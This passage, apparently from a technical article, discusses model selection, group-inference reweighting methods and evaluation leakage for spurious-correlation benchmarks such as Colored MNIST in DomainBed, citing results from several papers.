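ERM's 30.7% with balanced validation is almost the same as its 30.0% with oracle selection in DomainBed. Better selection seems to have found about the best model that ordinary training could produce, but that model was still poor, with a test score that implies at most 58% accuracy on colour-neutral data. The further gain of 39 points came from changing the training data, which gave the search better models to choose from.

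IRM's 40.1% is well short of the 65.2% obtained with oracle selection. The candidates may have been worse, since the two studies used different runs, or the pairs may not have removed all the influence of colour. The balanced set did not noticeably reduce accuracy on DomainBed's other two Colored MNIST tests, where ERM's scores changed by less than half a point.

Larger pretrained networks did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of several, including one with a billion parameters. Their average accuracies over the three Colored MNIST tests ranged from 48.9% to 52.5%, compared with 51.5% for ERM with ordinary validation. The largest models scored over 98% on PACS, so good general features were not enough to stop the last layer from relying on colour.

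#### When the user can label the spurious feature

Choosing a model is much easier if the practitioner already suspects colour and can record it for each validation image. They can then calculate accuracy separately for images whose colour matches the label and those whose colour doesn't, and average the two, without collecting a balanced set. The colour rule scores 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%, while the shape rule scores 75% on both. DomainBed's validation split for this test has about 9,300 images, of which about 1,400 have the less common colour for their label.

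A set of 100 colour-balanced images would be enough to detect heavy reliance on colour, because the 25-point difference in accuracy between the shape rule and the colour rule is nearly four times its standard error. Choosing between similar checkpoints that differ by only two points could require several thousand images.

Such labels help only if someone has identified the right feature. For example, a validation set balanced by colour would not reveal that a model relies on stroke thickness.

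### Methods that infer the groups

Several methods try to find the exceptions to a spurious correlation without group labels for the training images. Jo and colleagues compare some of them on the version of Colored MNIST with balanced validation colours. One method, JTT, trains a first model, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. LEIA, a 2026 method, finds directions in the network's features along which errors are concentrated, then adjusts the classifier's output along them. JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.3% (±5.1) and LEIA 56.0% (±4.8), compared with 3.4% for ERM.

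These methods still used group labels for the validation images, as did every method in the comparison except ERM, so they don't solve the selection problem for someone who has no such labels. Some of the benefit attributed to the training methods in the comparison also comes from better selection. In experiments by Li and colleagues, better selection alone tripled ERM's test accuracy, although on a different version of the dataset.

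Using errors to find exceptions is risky when labels are noisy, because a model also gets mislabelled images wrong. When Jo and colleagues added 30% label noise to Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of AFR, which gives more weight to images with a high loss, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%.

Colored MNIST is less vulnerable than its 25% label noise suggests, because each digit's colour is based on its label after any flipping. In the original training data, only a quarter of the digits that the colour rule gets wrong are mislabelled. If the labels had been flipped after the digits were coloured, the proportion would be about 65%, and a method like JTT would mostly give extra weight to wrong labels.

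Training of the first model must also stop after it has learned colour but before it has memorised the exceptions, because a network with 100% training accuracy makes no errors that could identify them. Early stopping could therefore help find the exceptions, even though it is a poor way to choose the final model.

Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, does not rely on errors. It compares the features of each training image with those of validation images that have the same label but the less common colour for that label, and gives more weight to the most similar training images. On average, training images with the less common colour for their label received about 2.1 times the normal weight, and the others about 0.7 times. After reweighting, colour matched the label in about 59% of the training data by weight, down from 80%. Shape matched it in 75%, so the best rule for the reweighted data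 was to predict from shape. However, Jo and colleagues list as a limitation that the method depends on a representative, labelled validation set.

### How reliable are published scores?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a training method for generalising to new environments also specify how to choose its settings. They argue that selection is itself a learning problem that requires assumptions about the test data, so a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They also recommend that researchers clearly label results from oracle selection and limit access to the test environment. They warn against comparing one method's oracle results with the results of another method tuned without test data.

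*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows why these details matter. The paper tests HGP and Hutchinson, two new methods for aligning the curvature of the loss between environments, on the original version of Colored MNIST. The last column of the table applies the formula for colour-neutral accuracy, using training accuracy in place of validation accuracy.

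| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Implied colour-neutral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 52.6% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 69.6% |
| Fishr | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.3% |
| HGP | 71.0% | 69.4% | 70.3% |
| Hutchinson | 61.7% | 74.0% | 67.4% |

For their new methods, Hemati and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 1 to about 91,257 at step 190 of 501. They took these values from a grid search for IRM, but do not state in the main text which data they used to score the settings. They probably did not use accuracy in the training environments, because IRM's was 15 points lower than ERM's and a search that included weak penalties would have selected one of those instead. The scores show that these methods can learn to use shape with a suitable penalty, but not that a user without test data would have found that penalty. The paper's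 main table of DomainBed results does not include Colored MNIST.

Hutchinson's 74.0% is also less impressive than Hemati and colleagues suggest. They call it near-optimal because shape alone can give at most 75%, but the model scored 12 points higher at test than in training, so its predictions must have gone against colour more often than with it. Its implied colour-neutral accuracy is the lowest of the five methods designed to avoid spurious features, although the difference from IRM is within the reported variation.

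Test data can influence model selection even when a paper names its selection method. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers can use test results to narrow the range of settings before starting a formal search, even if that search then follows DomainBed's rules exactly. They also argue that choosing by worst-group validation accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim not to need group information.

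Yu and colleagues compared oracle selection with ordinary validation on two large image collections, DomainNet and NICO++, to estimate how much test data could help. Oracle selection's advantage was between 0.07 and 1.26 points. In DomainBed's results for Colored MNIST with reversed colours, the advantage was 20 points for ERM and 55 for IRM. Undisclosed use of test data could therefore distort a Colored MNIST score far more than a score on DomainNet or NICO++.

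Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model in several new environments, because it is harder to tune one model to all of them. In their experiments, choosing a model for three test environments instead of one reduced the advantage of oracle selection by 35% to 79%. On Colored MNIST, adding a second test environment with a colour-flip rate of 0.1 would remove the reward for contradicting colour, because colour would not predict the label across the two environments combined.
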